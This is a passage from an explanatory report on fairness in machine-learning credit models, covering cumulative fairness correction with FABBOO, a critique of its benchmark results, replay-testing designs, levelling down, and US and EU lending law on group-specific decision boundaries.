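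An equal opportunity gap can close because people are worse off. In the earlier example, the lender refused 45 of the 300 women who would repay. If 30 of those 45 get into difficulties without credit, they may no longer be able to repay a loan. In that case, if everyone applies again and the lender makes the same decisions, it approves 255 of the 270 women who would now repay, or 94%, while the men's rate is still 90%. The gap for the new round has moved from 0.05 to −0.044, apparently in women's favour, because 30 women the lender wrongly refused no longer count as repayers. Valdrighi and colleagues identify the same problem in their model when refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do.

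Accuracy can be misleading too. In one simulation, applicants' scores could fall after a default but never rise. Giving fairness more weight led the lender to approve more black applicants who were likely to default. Their scores then dropped, so the lender correctly refused more of them in the next round and its accuracy improved.

Approval rates also ignore the size of the loan. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, simulate two groups with the same incomes and the same 50% chance of approval, but one group asks for $50,000 more on average. Equalising approval and error rates left that group with about $25,000 more per applicant. Pichler and colleagues consider this unfair. That seems right if members of the other group ask for less because they expect to be refused, but less so if they want smaller loans.

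To see how its decisions affect people, the lender could record how each applicant's credit score changes over the following year and compare the average change for men and women. It would need to include the people it refused and those who never apply again, so its own records wouldn't be enough. A credit bureau could supply the missing scores, but the lender would still have to work out how much of the change its decisions had caused.

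## Testing a cumulative fairness method and reading published results

Most of the evidence for cumulative correction comes from one set of experiments, in which Iosifidis and colleagues compared FABBOO with six other methods on nine datasets. FABBOO had the smallest average gap and the highest average balanced accuracy. But most of the datasets were not real streams, and some of the comparisons were weaker than they look.

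### Datasets and settings

| Dataset | Records | Protected group | Label listed as positive | Share positive | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,175 | Women | Income under $50,000 | 25% | Shuffled |
| Bank Marketing | 40,004 | Married people | Subscription | 12% | Shuffled |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Black people | Recidivism | 47% | Shuffled |
| Default | 30,000 | Women | Default on a payment | 22% | Shuffled |
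| KDD Census | 299,285 | Women | Income under $50,000 | 6% | Shuffled |
| Law School | 18,692 | Women | Bar exam | 10% | Shuffled |
| Loan | 21,443 | Women | Loan repaid | 44% | By time |
| NYPD | 311,367 | Women | Felony | 21% | By time |
| Synthetic | 150,236 | Artificial group | Artificial label | 24% | By time, with five drifts |

The researchers averaged results over ten random orders for the six shuffled datasets and ran the other three datasets once. FABBOO used 20 trees, a decay factor of 0.9 for the class shares, a window of 2,000 and a tolerance of 0.0001.

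They measured predictive performance by balanced accuracy, recall, the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two labels, and kappa, which is 0 for a classifier that agrees with the true labels only as often as expected by chance and 100% for a perfect one. They measured fairness by the cumulative gap at the end of the stream.

### Average results

Two of the six competitors try to be fair (FAHT and label swapping), and two do not (C-SMOTE and plain boosting, which the paper calls OSBoost). The other two are variants of FABBOO. OFIB leaves out the correction for class imbalance, and CFBB monitors chunks of 1,000 cases instead of the whole record. These are the averages when the aim was statistical parity, ignoring the sign of each gap:

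| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|
| FABBOO | 71.14% | 0.0066 |
| C-SMOTE | 70.17% | 0.135 |
| OFIB (no class correction) | 64.5% | 0.0097 |
| Plain boosting | 63.7% | 0.078 |
| Label swapping | 63.2% | 0.1981 |
| CFBB (chunks) | 62.0% | 0.0518 |
| FAHT | 61.3% | 0.063 |

FABBOO's lead over C-SMOTE in balanced accuracy is less solid than its lead in fairness. C-SMOTE scored higher on four of the nine datasets, and FABBOO's higher average depends on large leads on Default and NYPD. On the other seven datasets, C-SMOTE averaged about 0.9 points higher. FABBOO therefore achieved a much smaller gap at roughly the same accuracy.

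Comparing plain boosting with OFIB gives the best evidence for the boundary rule, because the rule is the main difference between them. Adding it cut the average gap from 0.078 to 0.0097, and balanced accuracy rose slightly.

The comparison with label swapping is much less informative. Label swapping left a larger gap than plain boosting on all nine datasets, although it is designed to reduce the gap and did so in its developers' earlier experiments. It may work badly with the adaptive trees used here, or the implementation may be faulty. Either way, plain boosting is the better baseline. FABBOO's average gap is about a twelfth of plain boosting's and a thirtieth of label swapping's.

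In the equal opportunity test, FABBOO had the smallest average gap, 0.0103, and the highest balanced accuracy, 71.13%. OFIB had the next smallest gap, 0.0229, and C-SMOTE had the next highest balanced accuracy, 70.3%. Iosifidis and colleagues knew of no method designed for equal opportunity on streams by other researchers, so the test included no fairness-aware competitor from outside their group.

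The paper reports no results for predictive equality, on the grounds that it mirrors equal opportunity and behaves similarly. The formulas do mirror each other, but on KDD Census, equal opportunity is based on the 6% of people with a positive label and predictive equality on the other 94%, so the noise and the speed of correction could be quite different.

### Adult, Loan and NYPD

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the statistical parity results for three of them:

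| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Loan: accuracy | Loan: gap | NYPD: accuracy | NYPD: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABBOO | 76.3% | 0.0018 | 66.9% | 0.0317 | 62.1% | 0.0002 |
| C-SMOTE | 78.1% | 0.3237 | 69.2% | 0.0358 | 56.2% | −0.1483 |
| Plain boosting | 73.9% | 0.1783 | 68.7% | 0.0556 | 52.2% | 0.0075 |
| FAHT | 73.1% | 0.1675 | 65.6% | −0.0034 | 50.1% | −0.0007 |
| CFBB (chunks) | 61.6% | 0.1697 | 68.2% | −0.0644 | 50.1% | 0.0003 |

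"Accuracy" here means balanced accuracy.

The Adult dataset is the most convincing case. Plain boosting had a large gap, and FABBOO nearly eliminated it while increasing balanced accuracy. When the aim was equal opportunity, the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.012. Lammers and colleagues later ran FABBOO on Adult and got a similar parity gap and balanced accuracy, so two teams' experiments support the result.

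They also measured the fairness criteria that FABBOO was not targeting. The equal opportunity gap was 0.184 when FABBOO targeted statistical parity, and the statistical parity gap was 0.183 when it targeted equal opportunity. A small gap on the target measure is therefore little evidence that the gaps on other measures are small.

FABBOO had its worst result on Loan, the dataset closest to the lending example. It removed only 43% of plain boosting's gap and lost almost two points of balanced accuracy. The remaining gap is equivalent to 32 missing approvals for every 1,000 women. C-SMOTE does not correct for fairness, yet its gap was only slightly larger than FABBOO's and its balanced accuracy was more than two points higher. FAHT's gap was about a tenth of FABBOO's, with a loss of 1.3 points of balanced accuracy. Loan also contributes more than half of the sum used to calculate FABBOO's average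 gap, which would be 0.0035 without it.

On NYPD, plain boosting already had a gap of 0.0075, because it found only 6% of the felonies. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a method can learn a rare label, which FABBOO did, but a weaker test of the boundary rule. The experiments don't include a version of FABBOO with the class correction but without the boundary rule, so we can't tell how large the gap would be without that rule once the classifier finds half of the felonies.

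### Why most of the tests are not real streams

Shuffling a table spreads every kind of person evenly through it, which removes drift and seasonal changes in who applies and makes any bias in the labels equally strong throughout. But changes over time are the main reason to keep correcting a classifier. Without them, a boundary fitted once for each group on the first few thousand cases might have done almost as well as continual correction. The experiments don't include that comparison either.

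The ten shuffles also reuse the same records, so the standard deviations in the results show how much the order of the cases matters, but not how the method would perform on people from another year or country.

The two real streams have limits too. Iosifidis and colleagues cite valeria-io's project *bias-in-credit-models* as their source for Loan. According to that project, the records come from the public loan book of Bondora, an Estonian peer-to-peer lender. The average loan was about €2,100 over 38 months at 26% interest. The FABBOO test assumes that each label arrives before the next applicant, which is especially unrealistic for loans that long. A loan book also contains only funded loans, so the test has no information about applicants whom Bondora turned away.

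The synthetic stream is the only one of the nine with drift at known points. FABBOO's final gap on it was 0.0017, compared with 0.080 for plain boosting. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run on artificial data with simple features.

### Is cumulative correction better than short-term correction?

Iosifidis and colleagues conclude from CFBB's larger gaps that short-term correction can't deal with cumulative discrimination. CFBB is a poor test of this because it often classifies badly. On Adult, its recall was 98.7% but its kappa was only 13%, which implies that it predicted a high income for about 81% of people when only 25% had one.

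The earlier experiments by Iosifidis and Ntoutsi provide a fairer comparison. There, CFBB's recall on Adult was a reasonable 67%, and its balanced accuracy over seven datasets averaged 69.7%, compared with 72.0% for FABBOO. Its average gap was still 0.056, while FABBOO's was 0.0026. Since the two methods classified about equally well, this is better evidence that monitoring the whole record helps control the cumulative gap.

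FABBOO adjusts its decision boundary using the cumulative gap, and the researchers also score it by that gap. CFBB uses the gap in each chunk, which they don't include in their tables. CFBB might have treated men and women more equally from month to month, while FABBOO might have disadvantaged one group in some months and compensated for it in others. A fair comparison would use the same classifier for both methods, update the boundary after every case, change only the period over which the gap is measured for adjusting the boundary, and report both kinds of gap.

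The two papers' results also differ in ways that call for caution. Plain boosting's balanced accuracy on Loan rose from 63.8% in the 2020 paper to 68.7% in the 2021 paper, while its result on NYPD stayed the same to two decimal places. The number of Loan records did not change, so the data were probably prepared differently. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in FABBOO's Loan gap, from 0.0051 to 0.0317, is due to changes in FABBOO.

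In the 2020 equal opportunity results, each of the four methods has exactly the same gap on Loan as on NYPD, which is almost certainly a copying error. The same table lists a gap of 79 percentage points for plain boosting on Default, compared with 1.3 in the later paper. The 2021 figures are safer to cite for equal opportunity.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi chose FABBOO's settings by searching for values that did well across the test datasets, and the 2021 experiments kept the main settings. This gives FABBOO an advantage over competitors with default settings, though probably a small one, since results changed little in later tests across a wide range of tree counts and decay factors. Neither paper varies the tolerance.

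### What a positive decision means

Loan applicants want the positive decision, which is approval, but in several of the benchmark datasets the positive label is one that people would want to avoid. A statistical parity gap of zero means equal rates whichever label counts as positive. But FABBOO corrects only by giving the protected group more positive decisions, which in these datasets may hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

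In the Default dataset, the positive label is a missed payment. Plain boosting predicts default more often for men than for women, with a gap of 0.0195. FABBOO closes the gap by predicting default for more women. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, more women would be denied loans because of the correction.

The NYPD dataset raises a similar problem. Iosifidis and colleagues describe C-SMOTE's gap of −0.148 as reverse discrimination, meaning discrimination against men. But this gap means C-SMOTE predicts a felony more often for women. That could be good or bad for women, depending on whether the recorded sex is the suspect's or the victim's, which the paper doesn't specify.

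COMPAS is the most puzzling case. Read literally, plain boosting's gap of 0.273 means it predicts reoffending far more often for white people than for black people. The news organisation ProPublica, which published the data, found the opposite pattern in COMPAS's own risk ratings. The labels or the groups in the experiment may therefore be reversed from the paper's description. If they are not, FABBOO corrects the gap by predicting that more black people will reoffend. Iosifidis and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone who wants to rely on the COMPAS result should check the coding first.

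The other datasets need the same check. Adult's positive label must be an income over $50,000, not under, because only 25% of the labels are positive and most people in the data earn less than $50,000. Similarly, if only 10% of the law graduates have a positive label, the label probably means they failed the bar exam.

The choice of label matters even more for equal opportunity. If reoffending is the positive label, equal opportunity compares how often the classifier correctly identifies reoffenders in each group. It does not measure how often the classifier wrongly flags people who would not reoffend. Predictive equality covers those errors, but it is the measure without published results.

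### How fairness changes in models over time

Medicine provides stronger evidence that fairness changes after deployment. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals for American veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, for the original models and for copies they recalibrated whenever the predicted risks became unreliable.

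All three original models were more accurate for women at the start, and the difference between the sexes grew over the decade. Recalibration brought it back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for black patients than for white patients, and recalibration didn't close that gap.

The choice of measure could reverse the conclusion. In the original pneumonia model, predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, so the sexes became more alike on that measure. Recalibration then helped men more and restored the difference. Davis and colleagues suggest this was because men made up about 91% of cases and so had the most influence on the updates.

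These classifiers did not learn online from each case, and the researchers compared accuracy and reliability rather than cumulative approval rates. They also call the study exploratory and did not formally correct for testing many trends at once. Still, the study shows why a test should include a frozen copy of the classifier. Without one, testers cannot tell whether a gap comes from changes in the population or from the updates.

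Evidence for lending is weaker. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) retrained a credit model each year on all earlier years and tested it on the next, using data labelled 2015 to 2024. The statistical parity gap by race ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the equal opportunity gap from 0.01 to 0.08. The largest changes came in 2020 and 2021. But John calls the recession in those years simulated, so at least some of the data are probably synthetic.

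The model was also poor at identifying defaulters. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of default predictions that are correct, was generally below 0.07. Even if half of its default predictions were correct, it would have found fewer than 4% of defaulters. Predicting default so rarely limits how large the parity gap can be. John's results are useful for illustrating how drift can affect fairness, but they are not an estimate of how much real lenders' gaps change.

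### How to run a better test

A lender that wants to test a cumulative method should first write down which decision benefits the applicant and check that the code treats it as positive. It should then replay its past applications in date order, releasing each label only when it would have arrived. Replaying the applications from several starting dates is more informative than shuffling them several times.

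The replay should include at least four comparisons:

- the online classifier with no fairness correction
- the same classifier with a fixed boundary for each group, fitted on early data
- a frozen copy of the classifier that never updates
- the full method with its rule looking only at recent decisions

After every 1,000 applications, the lender should record the cumulative gap, the gap in a recent window, each group's approval rate, accuracy for each true label within each group, and the current decision boundaries. It should also report the largest cumulative gap after the burn-in, because the gap can be wide for most of the stream and still end near zero.

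Past data may not contain sudden changes, so the lender should add some at known points. To create drift, it can change some of the repayment labels for borrowers in one type of job from a set date, first for both sexes and then only for women. To create a burst of bias, it can lower women's scores for a while, which tests the boundary rule on its own. Changing some women's labels from "repaid" to "defaulted" instead tests whether the classifier learns the bias and how long it takes to unlearn it.

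Suppose the replay has 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The classifier approves 30% of men and 20% of women, and a fixed boundary of 0.44 for women would make the rates equal. After 5,000 women have applied, a burst of bias lowers the approval rate of the next 1,000 by ten percentage points. If the cumulative method has kept the record level until then and later favours women by five points until it has made up the loss, the results should look roughly like this:

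| Method | Final cumulative gap | Approvals women have lost | Window gap during the burst | Window gap after the burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fixed boundary of 0.44 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cumulative correction | 0 | 0 | up to 0.10 | −0.05, then 0 |

The fixed boundary prevents 1,000 of the 1,100 lost approvals. The cumulative method also makes up the last 100, over decisions on about 2,000 women. A test that compared the cumulative method only with no correction would attribute all 1,100 to it. The fixed boundary would do worse under lasting drift, so the lender should test that case as well.

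The lender should also vary the tolerance. If the cumulative gap is zero when the burst begins, it reaches only 100/6,000, or about 0.017, by the end. A tolerance of 0.05 would never trigger a correction, while a tolerance of 0.01 would trigger one after about 560 women. The same burst would show up much sooner in a shorter record, so a test should include both an early and a late burst and repeat each with several window sizes.

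### How failures look in a plot

The most useful plot puts the cumulative and window gaps in one panel, the two groups' approval rates in a second, the accuracy on each label in a third and the boundaries in a fourth, with vertical lines where the lender added drift or bias. The common failures then look like this:

| Failure | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| The classifier gives nearly everyone the same decision | The gaps are near zero, but both approval rates approach 0% or 100% and accuracy on one label collapses |
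| A long record hides new bias | The window gap jumps while the cumulative gap barely moves |
| The correction is too weak | The cumulative gap levels off above the tolerance, with the women's boundary only slightly below 0.5 |
| The correction keeps overshooting | The cumulative gap repeatedly crosses zero and the boundary swings up and down |
| The boundary is out of date | Women's approval rate changes sharply after drift, but their boundary takes a long time to respond |
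| The method ignores bias against men | The cumulative gap keeps falling below zero although the women's boundary is back at 0.5 |
| The mix of applicants distorts the record | The cumulative gap moves while the window gaps stay near zero |
| Labels for refused applicants are missing | The equal opportunity gap is exactly zero throughout |

Repayment and overshoot are easy to confuse because the window gap is negative in both. During repayment, the cumulative gap is still above zero and falling, whereas in an overshoot it has already passed zero. Readers can't tell the two apart from a table of final gaps, nor can they tell whether a gap like the 0.0317 on Loan was still shrinking when the data ran out or had stopped improving long before.

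## When group-specific boundaries do harm and when the law allows them

A group-specific correction that works well when replayed on a lender's own data can still widen the gap between groups on other data, and in some places the law prohibits the lender from using it.

### One method on eight datasets

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. It uses stored data to fit a separate boundary for each group, much as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The eight evaluations covered reoffending, income, bar exams (twice, with the same data), health care, school maths, farm loans and consumer loans from Lending Club. Each evaluation used two or three models, for a total of 21 combinations of evaluation and model.

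The table shows some of the results when the aim was statistical parity. The gap here is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive decisions, so it is never negative:

| Data and groups | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exams, race | Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 |
| Health care, race | Gradient boosting | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Reoffending, race | Logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 |
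| School maths, sex | Random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 |
| Farm loans, type of business | Gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Lending Club, income band | Gradient boosting | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 0.2 and widened in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. On the bar exam data, narrowing the gap reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 15 percentage points, although a random forest achieved a similar gap with a loss of one point.

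Most of the failures at large gaps came from tiny groups. The reoffending test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The gap of 0.714 is five-sevenths, so it almost certainly comes from comparing those two groups, a total of eight people. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the same model's gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187, and the overall tally rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The smallest groups have too few people to show whether the correction treated them well.

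The remaining failure, on school maths, came from fitting the boundaries to the model's training data. The random forest had memorised these records and classified all of them correctly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new pupils. Fitting the boundaries on separate data reduced the gap to 0.007.

FABBOO largely avoids this problem because its window stores the score each applicant received before the model trained on her case. However, a lender that rescored the window with its current model to keep the scores up to date could reintroduce the problem if the model tends to memorise its training cases.

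The evidence of harm at small gaps is weaker than the tally suggests. One of the three failures was a change from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two were on farm loans, where gradient boosting at first predicted default for only about 2% of businesses, so the gap could not be large. Afterwards it predicted default for 16% to 19%. The absolute gap tripled, but the ratio between the predicted default rates for partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to parity.

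On Lending Club data, the gap before any correction was only 0.024, but the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Narla recommends measuring the gap before correcting anything, and a lender should also measure the ratio of predicted default rates.

Reducing the gap may not be enough to justify deployment either. Narla simulated a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds 0.11 at each check and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 would set off the alarm on the third check. Nine of the 21 corrected models set it off within two checks because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. The gap in one of these nine had fallen from 0.290 to 0.193, which a one-time audit might have recorded as a success.

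### When approving one person means refusing another

A lender with a fixed amount to lend can approve an extra loan for a woman only by refusing someone else. In the earlier example, where it approved 30% of men and 20% of women, FABBOO's boundary of 0.41 raised women's approval rate to 35%. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women, that means 650 loans instead of 500. If the lender can fund only 500, it has to cut men's loans from 300 to 150 to keep women's rate at 35%. The shortfall then closes much faster, but new decisions favour women by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

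Aiming for equal approval rates is less drastic. In the first lending table, the lender can make the same 760 loans by approving 76% of each group, which means approving 24 more women and 24 fewer men. If the scores are accurate repayment probabilities, and average 0.52 for the men who lose loans and 0.48 for the women who gain them, the swap adds about one default.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, use a single boundary for everyone under a hard limit. They have in mind decisions such as who gets a scarce hospital place, so the positive decision goes to the people at highest risk. Their method first finds the boundary with the lowest loss:

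loss = α × share of high-risk people missed + β × share of low-risk people selected + γ × gap

The gap here is the equal opportunity gap, and the three weights reflect how much each problem matters. If too many people score above that boundary, the method raises the boundary until the number of people above it is within the limit.

When capacity was limited to 25% of people, that limit determined the boundary in 80.8% of 9,000 test configurations, and the weight on fairness had no effect in those cases. Adding capacity helped much more than changing the weights. Raising the limit from 10% to 30% increased average recall from 26% to 53%.

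Singh and colleagues report that their method found 41% to 70% of high-risk people, depending on the dataset, while a statistical parity rule found between 0.6% and 18%. This comparison makes parity look worse than it is, because on the diabetes data the parity rule selected only 0.9% of patients when it could have selected 25%. Separate boundaries that filled every available place would probably have done far better, and Singh and colleagues accept that group-specific rules can offer better trade-offs. Their method left equal opportunity gaps of 0.25 on the income data and 0.32 on the reoffending data.

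### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The gap alone can't reveal it. For the lender with 600 male and 400 female applicants, all but the first of these outcomes have a gap of zero:

| Outcome | Men approved | Women approved | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 70% | 760 |
| More loans for women | 80% | 80% | 800 |
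| Same number of loans | 76% | 76% | 760 |
| Levelling down | 70% | 70% | 700 |
| Both groups worse off | 60% | 60% | 600 |

Narla's Lending Club test had a result similar to the last row. The ratio between the poorest and richest borrowers fell from 2.8 to 0.97, close to parity, but the model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers in every income band to about 40%, twice the true default rate. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have turned away far more poor borrowers than before.

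The fairness rule may not be the main cause. Unlike the original model, ThresholdOptimizer also chose boundaries to maximise balanced accuracy, and this alone would make it predict a rare outcome more often. Narla didn't test a version with the new objective and no fairness rule, so we can't separate the two effects.

To detect levelling down, a lender can split the change in the gap into two parts:

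reduction in the gap = fall in men's approval rate + rise in women's approval rate

In the levelling-down row, the whole reduction of 0.10 comes from men. Approval rates also change with the economy, so the lender should compare its decisions with those the uncorrected classifier would have made on the same applicants. It can record both decisions for each application.

A fall in men's approval rate isn't always harmful. If the lender had been approving men who were likely to default, refusing them may be better for everyone. Some fall is unavoidable when the budget is fixed. The clearest warning sign of harm is a fall in total lending that the lender can't explain by fewer defaults.

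FABBOO can't level down in this way because it only lowers the protected group's boundary. This can still harm the group on datasets such as Default, where a positive decision is unwelcome.

### Using sex or race in American lending

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule applied equally to everyone disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Using a boundary of 0.41 for women and 0.5 for men is disparate treatment. A single boundary of 0.5 that approves 30% of men and 20% of women may have a disparate impact.

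The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, reproduced by the Department of Justice, prohibits discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The detailed rules are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, where *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to consider a protected characteristic in any system of evaluating creditworthiness unless another provision permits it. There is no general exception for closing a statistical gap, and the ban protects men as well as women. Under *§ 1002.4 General rules*, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", so good intentions don't excuse it.

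The rules differ for age because a lender may consider an applicant's age in order to favour someone aged 62 or over. A lower boundary for older applicants therefore appears to be lawful. A two-sided correction would not be, because it would disadvantage older applicants whenever they moved ahead of younger applicants.

Many lenders can't directly measure the gap between men and women. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally prohibits asking applicants about their race or sex. Home loans are an exception, because lenders have to collect this information for monitoring. Other lenders may ask in order to self-test their compliance, but applicants can decline to answer, and the lender can't use the answers in deciding their applications. A lender might therefore use self-test data to monitor cumulative fairness, but not to apply a decision boundary that depends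 on sex.

Lenders used to make group-specific loans mainly through special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who would otherwise not get it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs*, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. Programs that are run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by federal or state law still have more freedom.

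Singh and colleagues point out that in employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex.

### The change in disparate impact policy

Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2012) refers to an "effects test" from Supreme Court employment cases that Congress intended to apply to credit.

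The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the change carries out executive orders on fair lending. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral rule is still illegal if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

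The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, including companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, sued in May 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). They argue that the statute permits disparate impact claims, so the CFPB had no power to rule them out. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal.

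Before the change, American lenders faced two legal risks. Ignoring a large gap could lead to a disparate impact claim, and closing it with separate boundaries would be disparate treatment. The first risk is now much smaller under this Act, at least until the courts decide, but the second remains. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to close a gap, and they still can't use separate boundaries, the most direct way to close it.

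### The European rules

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

A lender that learns only from the loans it approves has this problem. A cumulative monitor could help the lender detect the effects of the feedback loop, but randomly approving some applicants it would otherwise refuse does more to break the loop. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a tolerance.

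The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and added Article 4a, on the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary, and the amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The main conditions are:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
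- the organisation limits re-use, applies strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, and restricts and documents access
- no other party receives or gets access to the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why using the data was necessary

The deletion rule fits a one-time correction better than a continuous one. A lender can keep running totals for each group without keeping individual records. But FABBOO's window requires individual scores linked to a group, and its boundary rule requires each new applicant's group. It is also unclear when a lender that corrects its boundary every day has finished correcting the bias.

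These conditions apply to special categories of data, which include race, religion and health but not sex. A lender that records applicants' sex still has to follow ordinary data protection law. Article 4a covers only the use of data, while European and national equality law determines whether a lender may set different boundaries for different groups.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so a stand-alone credit model has until December 2027 to comply. The permission in Article 4a applies earlier so that developers can prepare.

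### Are separate boundaries fair?

The best argument for separate boundaries is that the same score may correspond to different repayment rates in different groups. Suppose women who score 0.44 repay loans as often as men who score 0.50, because the model was trained mostly on data from men. With a single boundary of 0.50, women must then be more likely to repay than men to be approved. A lower boundary for women corrects the error and is easier to inspect than a change to the model's training.

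This argument fails if the scores are equally accurate for both groups. The lender would then refuse a man with a 49% chance of repaying and approve a woman with a 42% chance. It might still have a reason, such as past discrimination that lowered women's incomes, but it could not claim to be correcting its own mistake. Approving more women to make up for a past shortfall is even harder to defend, since the women who benefit are mostly not the women the lender refused.

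A lender can check which case it is in by comparing the repayment rates of men and women with similar scores. To include people below the boundary, it needs repayment data from applicants approved at random.

Separate boundaries also can't remove every kind of unfairness. Suppose the lender approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, so the error rates are equal, but 75% of men and 60% of women would repay. Then 90% of approved men repay, compared with 82% of approved women, so an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness for a woman.

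Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that a lender could in principle equalise both. It would first equalise the error rates, then change the rewards and penalties so that men and women chose to repay equally often. For example, it could offer women a larger discount on their next loan for repaying this one. But a man and a woman who were both approved would then get different terms because of their sex. Penn and Patty don't recommend this. They point out that institutions already vary the consequences of a decision, as with fines that depend on income, and that the choice needs an explicit justification.

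On balance, a separate boundary is reasonable where the law allows it and the lender has evidence that its scores underestimate one group. A gap in approval rates alone is not enough evidence.

### What to do when separate boundaries are barred

Lowering the boundary for everyone is the simplest alternative, but it may barely narrow the gap in approval rates. If a common boundary of 0.41 raises women's approval rate from 20% to 35% and men's from 30% to 44%, the gap falls only from 10 to 9 percentage points. More women get loans, but total lending rises by more than half.

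Singh and colleagues' method searches for a single boundary with a smaller gap. On the reoffending data, increasing the weight on fairness from 0.5 to 3 reduced the equal opportunity gap by 16% but also recall by 19%. When a fixed budget determines the boundary, the method can't reduce the gap.

It is usually better to find out why the model scores women too low. The lender may be treating part-time income as less reliable, which Regulation B prohibits it from doing automatically. The lender may also be missing a woman's record of repaying accounts in her husband's name. A lender that uses credit history must consider such accounts if she asks it to and can show that they reflect her own creditworthiness. Better information can both reduce the gap and improve accuracy, without using anyone's sex in the decision.

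The lender could also give everyone who scores between 0.41 and 0.5 a second review. Regulation B allows lenders to combine a credit score with a judgement about other evidence, such as cash flow. If the model underestimates more women than men, the review should help more women, even though the same standard applies to both.

Methods that use sex only during training, such as label swapping and fairness-aware trees, are less certain to be lawful. Their decisions don't depend directly on the applicant's recorded sex, but the lender still uses sex to build its system of evaluating creditworthiness. The lender also needs data on sex, which is hard to obtain because of the limits on asking applicants. Choosing a feature because it identifies women would be riskier still, since the feature could count as an intentional proxy.

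Finally, the lender can encourage more women to apply. Regulation B expressly allows advertising aimed at disadvantaged groups. This could increase the number of loans women receive and reach some women discouraged by past refusals, but it won't make women's approval rate equal to men's.
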